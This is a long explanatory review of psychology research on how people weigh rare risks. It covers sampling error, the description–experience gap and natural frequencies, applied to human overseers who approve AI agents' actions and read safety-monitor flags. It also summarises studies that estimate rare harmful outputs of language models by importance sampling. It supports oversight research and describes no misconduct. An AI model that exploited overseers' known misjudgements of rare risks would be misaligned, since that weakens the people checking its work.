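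People who can choose how much to sample stop well before they have enough samples to reliably reveal a rare failure. Hertwig and Pleskac report that people typically draw about seven times from each of two gambles, and that in 50.3% of trials in one experiment, they never saw the rare outcome. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* that such small samples were the largest reason people choose differently when they sample outcomes than when they read stated probabilities.

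### How small samples exaggerate differences

Small samples also distort comparisons. Hertwig and Pleskac describe a choice between $3 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of paying $32 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $3.20 on average, $0.20 more than the certain option. Someone who draws from it seven times has a 48% chance of winning nothing, in which case the certain option looks better by $3, or 15 times the true difference. With one win in seven, the gamble averages $4.57 and looks better by $1.57, and more wins exaggerate its advantage further.

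Hertwig and Pleskac call this the amplification effect. To see why it is general, let *Y* be the difference between the average outcomes of two samples, one from each option. Across many pairs of samples, *Y* averages out to the true difference, because samples that favour the worse option partly cancel those that favour the better one. The size of the difference, |*Y*|, has no sign, so nothing cancels. Its average is therefore at least as large as the true difference:

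E|*Y*| ≥ |E(*Y*)|.

The excess shrinks as the samples grow, because fewer of them point the wrong way.

In *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities* (Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig, 2010), students drew cards from a deck that paid a prize with a known probability between 10% and 90%, then chose between one more card and a certain payment. The researchers set the payment 0.20 Swiss francs above or below the deck's true average. The median difference between the payment and the average of the cards students drew was 1.30 francs after 5 cards and 0.44 francs after 50, which is 6.5 and 2.2 times the true difference.

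Small samples need not lead to bad choices. Hertwig and Pleskac simulated 1,000 random pairs of gambles and always picked the one with the higher sample average. They picked the better gamble about 60% of the time with one draw from each, and 81% of the time with seven. But the chance of winning in these gambles could be anything from 0 to 100%, so few of the choices depended on a rare event.

In the database script example, the decision depends on a rare failure, a deletion. On average, running the check is better than skipping it by 10 units. But about two times in three, a list of twenty sampled outcomes contains no deletions, which makes the check look worse by 10 units. A list with one deletion makes it look better by 40. The apparent difference, in either direction, averages about 23 units, more than double the true one.

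A choice feels easier when one option looks much better than the other. Hertwig and Pleskac asked people to rate the difficulty of each choice from 1 to 6. The median was 3 for people who read the true probabilities, 2 for people who drew their own small samples, and 1 for people who read the proportions from someone else's sample. This suggests that the exaggerated differences between options made the choice feel easier, rather than the act of sampling. An overseer who sees twenty outcomes without a failure may therefore feel comfortable approving a script.

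### Drawing more outcomes

A longer list would help, but halving the typical error in the share, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), takes four times as many outcomes. For the script, the error is 3.1 percentage points with 20 outcomes, and reducing it to half a point takes 784. The card draws in the study by Hau and colleagues followed the same pattern, with ten times as many draws reducing the average error from 12.3 points to 4.1.

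The overseer also has to read the list. At five seconds a line, 149 outcomes would take over twelve minutes, which may be longer than an engineer would need to check the script. Software could count the deletions instead, but then the overseer would get a number again and lose the benefit of seeing samples.

Even software struggles with very rare failures, because an event with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples to estimate reliably (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). Such failures are easy to miss in ordinary tests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always picked its top-scoring token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random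 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

Developers can sometimes extrapolate instead of drawing more samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad reply, fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a model needs more work before release, but it is too coarse for an overseer who has to tell 0.5% from 2%.

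### Matching the list to a known probability

If the agent already has a probability, a program can build a list that matches it, such as 50 outcomes with exactly one deletion. This removes sampling error. Quantile dotplots, which show evenly spaced outcomes from a distribution, use the same idea.

A list of outcomes matched to the estimated probability still has to be long. Showing a risk of *p* takes at least 1/*p* outcomes, which is 50 for a 2% risk, 200 for 0.5% and 1,000 for 0.1%. The assistant's report should also state that a program chose the outcomes to fit the estimate, or the overseer may mistake them for trial runs that confirm it. People may still respond differently to a matched list than to a stated probability. Hau and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw 80 matched draws chose differently than people did from a description.

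### Including failures on purpose

The third remedy keeps the list short by showing failures more often than they happen and attaching a weight to each outcome. Suppose the script deletes needed records only if it runs during a backup, and then does so half the time. Backups are in progress 4% of the time, which gives the overall risk of 2%. Twenty trial runs at random times would miss every backup 44% of the time. The developers could instead make all twenty runs during backups, see about ten deletions, and multiply the share by 0.04:

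10/20 × 0.04 = 2%.

The typical error of this estimate is 0.45 percentage points, the same as 980 runs at random times would give. Using fewer runs depends on knowing what triggers the failure and how often the trigger occurs. If the script can also fail at other times, these runs will miss those failures.

Importance sampling generalizes this method. Angell and colleagues took a language model and altered its internal activity to make harmful replies more common. They drew *k* replies from the altered model and estimated the original model's risk as

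(1/*k*) Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if reply *x*ᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*x*ᵢ) and *q*(*x*ᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models would write it. A reply that the altered model is 50 times as likely to write therefore counts for one fiftieth. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

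The method needs access to the model's internals and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. It can also miss the failures. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest events, importance sampling over possible inputs often found no examples and estimated their probability as exactly zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu consider the safer error in an audit for catastrophic risks.

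Liu and colleagues estimate the risk without the altered model. Their method starts many replies at once, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the failure. It then copies the beginnings that seem likely to fail and drops some of the common ones, dividing each group's weight equally among its members so that the total stays at 1. For example, a beginning with a weight of 0.05 might become five copies with a weight of 0.01 each. If two of the copies end in a deletion, they add 2 percentage points to the estimated risk. The estimate is right on average regardless of how the replies are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

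Both teams measured the accuracy of their estimates, but not how people read a weighted list. An overseer who saw ten deletions in twenty lines, each with a small weight beside it, might well conclude that the script fails half the time. A simpler layout would put the weights on groups instead of lines. It would show a few harmless outcomes under the heading "98% of runs end like these" and a few deletions under "2% of runs end like these". The overseer could then see what a deletion would destroy without inferring its probability from the number of lines.

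## How people weigh rare events when told and when shown

An overseer who reads that a risk is 2% may decide differently from one who sees outcomes drawn from that same risk. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. One reason for it is that a short list of outcomes usually contains no failure, but psychologists disagree about whether that is the only reason. Most of what they know about the gap comes from people choosing between gambles for small sums of money.

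*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the gap with the DTaP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look up its side effects read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors know these figures too, but they have also vaccinated many children and seen almost nothing go wrong. A doctor who has given the vaccine 1,000 times has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure follow. The parent and the doctor may therefore disagree about whether to vaccinate, even though they know the same numbers.

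### The 2004 sampling experiment

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three of six problems, each a choice between two options. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the option behind that button. Clicks were free, and students could make as many as they liked before choosing which option to play for money. Each problem was answered by 25 students in each group.

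In the problem closest to an overseer's decision, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Among students who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes.

The samplers' choices depended heavily on which outcomes they happened to see. The loss of 32 had a 10% chance, but 12 of the 25 samplers saw it in less than 10% of their draws from the gamble, and all 12 gambled. Those in this group who drew from the gamble ten times or fewer never saw the loss at all. The other 13 samplers saw the loss at least as often as expected, and only six of them (46%) gambled. That is not far from the 36% among students who read the odds, but 13 people are too few to show whether the remaining difference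 is real.

The same pattern appeared in the other problems.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
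| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |

Sampling made the gamble more popular in the first two rows, where the rare outcome is the bad one (losing 32, or winning nothing), and less popular in the other rows, where the rare outcome is the good one. The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every row except the last.

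### How much an outcome counts in a choice

Hertwig and colleagues describe these results in terms of decision weights. A decision weight is how much an outcome counts in someone's choice, and researchers infer it from what people choose, without asking them how likely the outcome is. The idea comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people value a gamble by multiplying the value *v* of each outcome *x* by a weight *w* that depends on its probability *p*, and adding up the results:

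*V* = Σᵢ *w*(*p*ᵢ) *v*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose losing 32 points feels exactly 32 times as bad as losing one. Someone is then indifferent between the certain loss of 3 and the gamble when *w*, the weight they give to the 32-point loss, satisfies 32*w* = 3, or *w* = 9.4%. A person who gambles acts as if the weight were below 9.4%, and a person who takes the certain loss acts as if it were higher. This threshold is close to the true probability of 10%, so a small change in weight is enough to reverse the choice. The jump from 36% to 72% could therefore occur even if the two groups had quite similar weights.

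When people read probabilities, they usually choose as if small ones were larger than they are. A common formula for this, which Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) use in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, is

*w*(*p*) = *δp*^γ / (*δp*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ).

If *γ* and *δ* are both 1, the weight equals the probability. A *γ* below 1 raises the weight of very small probabilities and lowers the weight of very large ones. *δ* raises or lowers all the weights together.

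With *γ* = 0.7 and *δ* = 1, a stated risk of 2% gets a weight of about 6%, and a stated risk of 0.5% gets 2.4%. An overseer with these weights would check any database script with a stated risk above 0.14%, although the approval threshold is 1%. They would be right to check the 2% script but would also check many scripts that should run unchecked. If the overseer instead saw sampled outcomes and gave the 2% risk less than half the weight it deserves, they would make the opposite mistake and let that script run unchecked.

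### How large the gap is

Later studies found smaller differences than the first one. The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Samplers and readers differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points in how often they chose as if a rare outcome mattered less than it should, and the difference was in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets. They differed by 13.4 points in how often they chose as prospect theory predicts with its standard weights, and that difference was in the expected direction in 29 of 35 data sets.

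These averages combine choices between a gamble and a certain result, where the gap was about 20 points, with choices between two gambles, where it was about 7.5. Wulff and colleagues point out that when both gambles contain a rare outcome, underweighting one may cancel the effect of underweighting the other. In choices between a gamble and a certain result, the gap was larger when the rare outcome was less likely. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference, and the gap shrank somewhat as people worked through more problems.

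Approving or checking the database script is a choice between a gamble and a certain result, because the cost of the check is fixed. The 20-point figure is therefore a better starting guess for overseers than the overall average. A 2% risk is also rarer than most of the rare events in these experiments, which suggests an even larger gap. But many of the experiments' gambles were worth nearly the same as the certain alternative, so a small change in the weight people gave the rare event could change their choice. Checking the script costs half as much as the average loss it prevents, so an overseer would have to give the risk far too little weight to approve the script without checking.

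Some oversight decisions are closer to a choice between two gambles. If the check misses half of the dangerous scripts, ordering it still leaves a 1% chance of losing needed records. An overseer might also have to choose between two plans an agent proposes, each with a small chance of damage. The gap would probably be smaller in these cases.

In the meta-analysis, when people chose how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials, usually the rare one. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of trials. They took a median of 14 draws across both options when one option was certain and 22 when both were gambles. They took only one or two more draws when a loss was possible.

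### The case for sampling error alone

Someone who ignores a possible loss may be reasoning well from a sample that contained no losses. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, therefore divide apparent underweighting into three parts. Sampling error is the difference between an event's true probability and its share of the sample. Judgement error is the difference between that share and the probability the person believes. Only the third part, the difference between the believed probability and its effect on the choice, concerns weighting.

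Fox and Hadar reanalysed the 2004 data using prospect theory with its standard weights. The theory correctly predicted 27% of the samplers' choices when they applied it to the true probabilities, and 69% when they applied it to the proportions each student had actually seen. It correctly predicted 63% of the choices made by students who read the odds. Fox and Hadar concluded that people weigh the rare events they see much as they weigh the ones they read about, and that sampling error explains almost all of the gap between the two groups.

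In *Biased samples not mode of presentation* (2008), Rakow, Demes and Newell tested the same idea directly by giving some people a written summary of what another person had drawn, so that both had the same information. The readers chose almost exactly as the samplers did, and Rakow and colleagues concluded that the mode of presentation has no effect once the information is identical. In the figures Hau and colleagues compiled from this experiment, the gap between readers and samplers was 24 points when readers got the true odds and 5 or 6 when they got the odds from someone's sample.

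This evidence is weaker than it looks because short samples make many choices trivial. In the 2004 problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the prize, so they were choosing between 3 points and a button that had only ever given them nothing. Almost any theory predicts they would take the 3 points, so their choices reveal little about how they weigh rare events. Hau and colleagues raise the same objection to the experiment with written summaries. The true difference in value between its options was typically 0.125, but small samples amplified it to 2, which made the better-looking option obvious in either form.

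### Matched groups after 5 and 50 cards

A fairer test needs longer samples, which leave the choice difficult. In the card experiment by Hau and colleagues, 40 students drew one card at a time. After 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 cards, they chose between another card and the certain payment. Another 40 students read each deck's true odds. The two groups' choices differed by 24 percentage points on average after 5 cards. After 50 cards, they still differed by 20 points, although the average sampling error had fallen by two thirds.

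Hau and colleagues then paired 40 new students with the 40 who had drawn cards. Each new student read percentages calculated from their partner's cards. For example, if the partner had seen 32, 0, 0, 32 and 32 francs, the new student read that there was a 60% chance of winning 32 francs. The table shows how often each group gambled on decks that had a 10% or 20% chance of paying nothing, averaged across decks. It also includes 40 students who saw all their cards laid out together.

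| What students saw before choosing | Gambled after 5 cards | Gambled after 50 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cards one at a time | 54% | 53% |
| The same cards laid out together | 60% | 65% |
| Percentages calculated from the same cards | 57% | 33% |
| The deck's true percentages, with no cards | 24% | 24% |

After 5 cards, the students who read percentages gambled about as often as those who had drawn the cards. A deck that pays nine times in ten produces five wins in a row 59% of the time, and the reader then sees a 100% chance of winning, which makes the choice easy. After 50 cards, an unbroken run of wins almost never happens. The students who had drawn the cards still gambled on about half the decks, but those who read the percentages gambled on only a third.

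On decks where winning was rare, both groups gambled 35% of the time after 50 cards. The difference between the groups therefore came from decks where losing was rare, which is the case that matters to an overseer. In that case, someone who reads "2%" may be more cautious than someone who sees enough outcomes to work out the same figure.

Other differences between the groups could have contributed. The students who drew cards knew they were learning about a single deck. Hau and colleagues told the readers that the gamble could change from one choice to the next, because otherwise the changing percentages would have made no sense. Someone who draws 50 cards also has reason to doubt that they give the exact odds, while someone who reads "a 10% chance" may take it at face value.

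Wulff and colleagues looked for the same effect in their much larger dataset, using 3,681 trials in which the rate at which a person saw an outcome was within a tenth of its true probability. An outcome with a 10% chance, for example, had appeared between 9% and 11% of the time. The gap remained across these trials, and it appeared in five of the six problems that had enough of them for a separate comparison.

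They also list eleven comparisons from experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error. The gap averaged 14.8 points across these comparisons, with a range of 3.5 to 26.1, and some of the methods had side effects, such as making choices trivial. Sampling error is the best-supported cause of the gap, but these results make it unlikely to be the only one. It is uncertain how much of the gap would remain without sampling error.

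In the experiment with 80 matched draws that Hau and colleagues cite, people's choices differed from those of readers by 19 points on average, compared with 31 points for people who sampled freely. This suggests that having a program match a list of outcomes to the agent's estimate would remove a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

### Four possible causes in one experiment

Cubitt and colleagues set out to separate the possible causes. They divided 198 people into five groups and had them choose between guaranteed sums and gambles on decks of 40 cards.

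- One group read the percentages of each colour in the deck.
- Another turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and could see a record of the cards while choosing.
- A third group also turned over the whole deck but had no record, which tests the effect of memory.
- A fourth had the record but did not know that it covered the whole deck, which tests the effect of ambiguity, or not knowing the exact odds.
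- The last group saw only 18 cards, a number that could not match the true percentages. This tests the effect of sampling error.

For each person, Cubitt and colleagues calculated the share of six choices that were consistent with giving rare events too much weight. This share was 9.35 percentage points lower in the sampling groups than among people who read the percentages, a difference close to the average in the meta-analysis. Seeing the rare card less often than its true probability was the only cause that had a statistically significant effect by itself. Memory, ambiguity and the form of the information each moved choices in the expected direction, but none of these effects was statistically significant.

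Each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed small effects from the other causes. Cubitt and colleagues found some sign of such an effect when they estimated decision weights from all the choices. People who turned over the whole deck without a record gave a 2.5% chance of winning significantly less weight than people who read the percentage. These groups differed in both the form of the information and the need to remember it, and the results suggest that memory mattered more.

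The estimated weights are also evidence against the idea that seeing outcomes in itself makes people underweight rare events. In every group with no sampling error, people gave rare events more weight than their probability warranted, though less so when they had seen outcomes. When people had seen the rare card too few times, this overweighting and the sampling error roughly cancelled out, so their choices looked as if they were using the true probabilities.

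Other researchers disagree even about the direction of the difference that remains. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur cite two analyses in which people overweighted rare events more strongly after seeing them than after reading about them. Wulff and colleagues reviewed published estimates of how samplers weigh rare events and found 12 analyses that reported underweighting and 14 that reported overweighting. Their own analysis suggests that the weighting depends on the type of choice. When samplers chose between a gamble and a certain result, the best-fitting weights were close to the proportions they had seen. When they chose between two gambles, they seemed to overweight rare events, as people do when they read the probabilities.

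### Seeing the whole list at once

Showing an overseer twenty outcomes on one screen may not work like stating a probability, even though the overseer doesn't have to remember them. In the experiment by Hau and colleagues, some students were in much the same position. They saw the same cards in the same order as students who drew one at a time, but they saw several at once, and all the cards so far were still in view when they chose. The two groups chose similarly, and if anything the students who could still see their cards differed more from those who read the true odds. On decks with a 90% chance of winning, they gambled significantly more often than the students who had to remember their cards.

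In Cubitt and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who could see a record of all 40 cards and knew that these were the whole deck had decision weights almost identical to those of people who read the percentages. This may be because they could count the cards to get the exact odds, whereas 50 random cards give only an estimate. But people who had the same record without knowing it was complete also did not differ significantly from those who read the percentages, so this explanation is not fully convincing.

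When a program has matched a list to the agent's estimate, a developer could still draw on the comparison and add a note to the report that the overseer can count the outcomes to get the exact figure. It is unclear whether the overseer would then give a rare failure the same weight as when the probability is stated, because both experiments used gambles that could win money or nothing, and neither included losses.

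It may also help to state which failures are possible. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, argue that much of the gap arises because readers, unlike samplers, know which outcomes are possible and which are certain. Someone who has drawn seven zeros doesn't know that a loss of 32 is possible. Wulff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received a complete list of possible outcomes after sampling overweighted rare events, though less than people who read the odds. An agent could add a line such as "This script can also delete invoices, although none of these twenty outcomes shows it."

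Many overseers will see one option described and the other sampled. For instance, an agent might state the cost of a check as a number but show the risk of running the script as a list of outcomes. Tiede and colleagues studied such choices in two experiments. People weighed outcomes differently when both gambles were described than when both were sampled. When one gamble was described and the other sampled, people weighed the outcomes of both in the same way and did not favour either form. Sampling error can still mislead overseers, but an agent that states the risk of one plan and shows outcomes for another may not bias the comparison further.

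### Whether the last outcomes count most

The order of the outcomes could matter too. In the 2004 experiment, the average results in the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Hertwig and colleagues saw this as a second reason why rare events get too little weight. If recent outcomes count more, a loss near the beginning of a long sample has less influence on the choice, and a rare loss is unlikely to be among the last few draws.

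Wulff and colleagues found this recency effect only when people decided for themselves when to stop. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, early and late outcomes predicted choices equally well. Forgetting is therefore an unlikely cause, since the fixed samples were often longer and should have been harder to remember. People may instead stop soon after seeing outcomes that decide their choice, which would explain why the last outcomes agree with it.

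An agent that always shows twenty outcomes would probably avoid the effect. A "show another" button could bring it back, because an overseer who wants to approve the script could stop as soon as the results look good.

### Pictures instead of numbers

The experiments so far compared written odds with sequences of numbers, but a report can also show odds as pictures. *Comparing the Description-Experience Gap Across Numerical and Pictographic Risk Representations*, a recent preprint, separates the effect of seeing pictures instead of numbers from the effect of sampling outcomes instead of seeing a summary. In two preregistered experiments, each participant chose between gambles in four conditions: a written numerical summary, a summary drawn as an array of icons, numbers sampled one at a time, and outcomes sampled one at a time from an icon array. A typical choice was between £18 for certain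 and a gamble with a 90% chance of £20 and a 10% chance of £8.

The gap between choices from description and choices from experience was smaller with icons than with numbers, mainly because describing the odds with icons brought people's choices closer to those they made from experience. The second experiment kept past draws visible in some conditions, which reduced the need for memory, and drew samples automatically in others, which reduced the effort. The results held in both cases.

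This fits Hau and colleagues' finding that laying all the cards out did not make people choose like those who read percentages. Both results suggest that seeing individual outcomes can change a choice even when people don't have to remember them. In an exploratory analysis in the preprint, the size of the gap also depended strongly on whether people saw every possible outcome while sampling. This again suggests that failing to see rare outcomes is a major cause of the gap.

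A smaller gap doesn't mean better decisions. If people overweight a stated 2%, an icon array that reduces its weight might bring them closer to the right threshold, but if it reduces the weight too far, they will approve scripts they should check.

### Accurate estimates with little effect on the choice

People who sample outcomes can usually estimate accurately how often they saw each one. In a replication of the 2004 experiment, Fox and Hadar asked 46 students at Ben-Gurion University to estimate the probability of each outcome they had drawn. The typical student's estimates correlated at 0.97 with the proportions they had seen and were off by an average of 6 percentage points. That is accurate for gambles with probabilities from 2.5% to 100%, but it may not be accurate enough for an overseer who has to tell 0.5% from 2%.

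*The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews this and similar evidence and reports that people's estimates of the rare events they have sampled are about right or slightly too high. Underestimation therefore can't explain why rare events seem to have too little influence on choices. Hau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people drew 100 times and estimated the probabilities very accurately, yet their choices still differed by about 15 points from those of people who read the probabilities.

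One explanation is that people don't use their estimate of the probability when they choose. Hertwig and Erev describe a competition in which research teams tried to predict choices between a gamble and a certain result. The leading models of choices from experience all assumed that people recall about five past outcomes of each option and pick the option that did better in those outcomes. Someone who chooses this way can know that a loss of 32 happens 10% of the time and still gamble because none of the five outcomes they recall is a loss. If they recall outcomes at random, this would happen 59% of the time. With a 2% chance of a deletion, all five recalled outcomes would be harmless 90% of the time, however many outcomes the person had originally seen.

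A simpler possibility is that people compare averages and never think about probabilities. Wulff and colleagues found that samplers chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when they had missed one. Readers chose the option with the higher true average only 55% of the time. Samplers' choices were thus more consistent with what they had seen than readers' choices were with what they had read, partly because small samples make the options look further apart.

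Whether overseers are shown outcomes or told a probability, asking them how likely a deletion is won't reveal how much that risk will affect their decision. An overseer who has looked through a long list of sampled outcomes might correctly answer 2% and still approve the script as if the risk were below 1%. Another who reads "0.5%" might repeat the number exactly but order a check that costs more than it saves.

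## Saying "2 in 100" instead of "2%"

An overseer's decision can depend on how a report words a risk, as well as on whether they read about the risk or see outcomes. The easiest change for a developer is to replace "2%" with "2 in 100". Psychologists have good evidence that people reason better with some kinds of counts than with percentages, but most of it comes from asking people to work out how likely something is after a warning, which is harder than reading a single number.

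### What a flagged action means

Overseers face this task whenever a monitor, a program that checks an agent's actions, flags one as suspicious. Suppose that 2% of the agent's actions are harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones. When it flags an action, the overseer wants to know how likely that action is to be harmful.

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write *H* for a harmful action, *F* for a flag, and *P*(*F* | *H*) for the probability of a flag if the action is harmful. Then

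*P*(*H* | *F*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*F* | *H*) / [*P*(*H*) × *P*(*F* | *H*) + *P*(not *H*) × *P*(*F* | not *H*)]

= (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018/0.116,

or about 16%.

The answer is easier to work out by imagining 1,000 actions. Twenty are harmful, and the monitor flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. So 18 of the 116 flagged actions are harmful, which is again about 16%.

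These counts are natural frequencies, meaning that they keep the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. Normalized frequencies lose it because each count starts again from 100. The overseer would read that 2 in 100 actions are harmful, and that the monitor flags 90 in 100 harmful actions and 10 in 100 harmless ones. To work out what share of flagged actions are harmful, the overseer would have to account for harmless actions outnumbering harmful ones by 49 to 1, which takes the same multiplication as with percentages. Without that step, the 90 and the 10 look comparable, and the overseer could wrongly conclude that 90 out of every 100 flagged actions are harmful.

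With an approval threshold of 1%, the overseer should check every flagged action, even though five in six are harmless. The rest can run, since only 2 of the 884 unflagged actions are harmful. Someone who thought a flag meant a 90% risk would make the same decisions at this threshold, but would order needless checks if the threshold were between 16% and 90%.

The base rate can also reverse the decision. If only 0.1% of actions are harmful, the same monitor flags 9 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones in every 10,000. A flagged action then has a 0.9% chance of being harmful, just below the 1% threshold, so the overseer should let it run.

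### How many people get it right

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of this kind. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. A woman who tests positive then has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the result from Bayes' rule, allowing for rounding, and the student's written work showed a valid method.

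Students solved 16% of the problems when they read percentages and 46% when they read natural frequencies. Each student also attempted a shorter version of the problems that gave only the two figures needed. For the monitor, those figures would be the 116 of every 1,000 actions that it flags and the 18 of every 1,000 that are both harmful and flagged. The shorter version helped more with percentages, where correct answers rose from 16% to 28%, than with natural frequencies, where they rose from 46% to 50%.

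Professionals also benefit from natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports results for medical students, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* does so for people in business. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) meta-analyzed 35 papers and estimated how well people would do on the task without diagrams or other help.

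| People tested | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students, full version | 16% | 46% |
| Salzburg students, short version | 28% | 50% |
| Medical students, four tasks | 7% | 45% |
| Managers, four tasks | 20% | 39% |
| Meta-analysis, plain version | 4% | 24% |

The students' wrong answers suggest how overseers might misread a flag. The most common mistake in Salzburg was to answer with how often the condition and the evidence for it occur together, which would be 1.8% for the monitor. Some students gave the detection rate, which would be 90%, and others subtracted the false-alarm rate from it, which would give 80%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also cite an earlier study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the risk after a positive mammogram between 70% and 80%.

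Describing groups instead of individuals isn't enough to prevent these mistakes. In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared "1% of women" with a probability of 1% for one woman. Fifteen students attempted 540 tasks in each wording, and solved 60 with group percentages and 66 with individual probabilities. Similar results are expected because both wordings require the same calculation. Normalized frequencies, such as "90 in 100", also require it, so McDowell and Jacobs classed them with probabilities. They found only four comparisons that used normalized frequencies, so there is little direct evidence about this wording even for this task.

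### Why most people still fail

Three quarters of people get the plain version of a Bayesian reasoning problem wrong even when it is stated in natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, looked for the reason in the written calculations of 180 students, most of them training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem stated in probabilities and one stated in counts. The problem stated in counts asked for a proportion, so that students could answer with either counts or a probability.

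In 49% of the tasks stated in counts, students turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. They solved 61% of the tasks in which they kept the counts, but only 9% of those in which they converted them. When a task was stated in probabilities, students rarely changed them into counts, but those who did were right 53% of the time, compared with 13% for those who didn't.

Students chose their own method, but there is little sign in the data that the better ones preferred counts. A group with more mathematical training used counts about as often as everyone else, though it solved 50% of its tasks and the others solved 21%. Weber and colleagues attribute the conversions to habit, since German schools teach probability calculations for years and hardly use natural frequencies. An engineer who oversees agents may well have the same habit.

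Arithmetic is another obstacle. According to the review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, performance drops sharply when people need more than one operation, even if each one is simple. McDowell and Jacobs cite an experiment in which correct answers fell from 55% with one step to 10% with four.

A report can avoid both problems by giving the result of the calculation. An overseer who reads "Of 116 flagged actions, 18 were harmful" has nothing to add up or convert. The same is true of "This flagged action has a 16% chance of being harmful," although an overseer who knows that the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions may find 16% hard to believe without the counts.

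### Evolved counting or visible sets

Psychologists broadly agree that natural frequencies help, but they have argued for decades about why. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people learned about risks by encountering cases one at a time, without percentages. In their example, an old physician in a society without writing has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a new disease. Eight of the 10 had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the others. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance of disease, and can ignore how common the disease is overall. If minds evolved to keep tallies like these, they should work best with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also note that counts make the calculation shorter and keep it in whole numbers, which is true whatever the evolutionary history.

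According to the rival nested-sets account, people do well with any layout that lets them see the harmful flagged actions as part of all the flagged actions. A diagram could do this as well as counts.

One way to separate the effect of nesting from that of counts is to describe a single event but keep the nesting, as in "there are 116 chances in 1,000 that the monitor flags this action, and 18 chances in 1,000 that it is also harmful". If only nesting mattered, people should do as well with chances as with counts. McDowell and Jacobs pooled the three papers that made this comparison and estimated that 19% of people succeed with chances and 40% with counts. Both estimates are very imprecise, but the advantage for counts was statistically significant. It could reflect an evolved skill, or just the odd wording of the "chances" version.

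Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, reasoned that the ability to think a problem through should matter little if people process counts automatically, but a lot if they have to work out how the sets fit together. Differences in how people think did predict their performance, which favours nested sets. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, side with the evolutionary account and object to this kind of inference because people with greater ability do better at most word problems, so their success here reveals little about how the mind handles counts.

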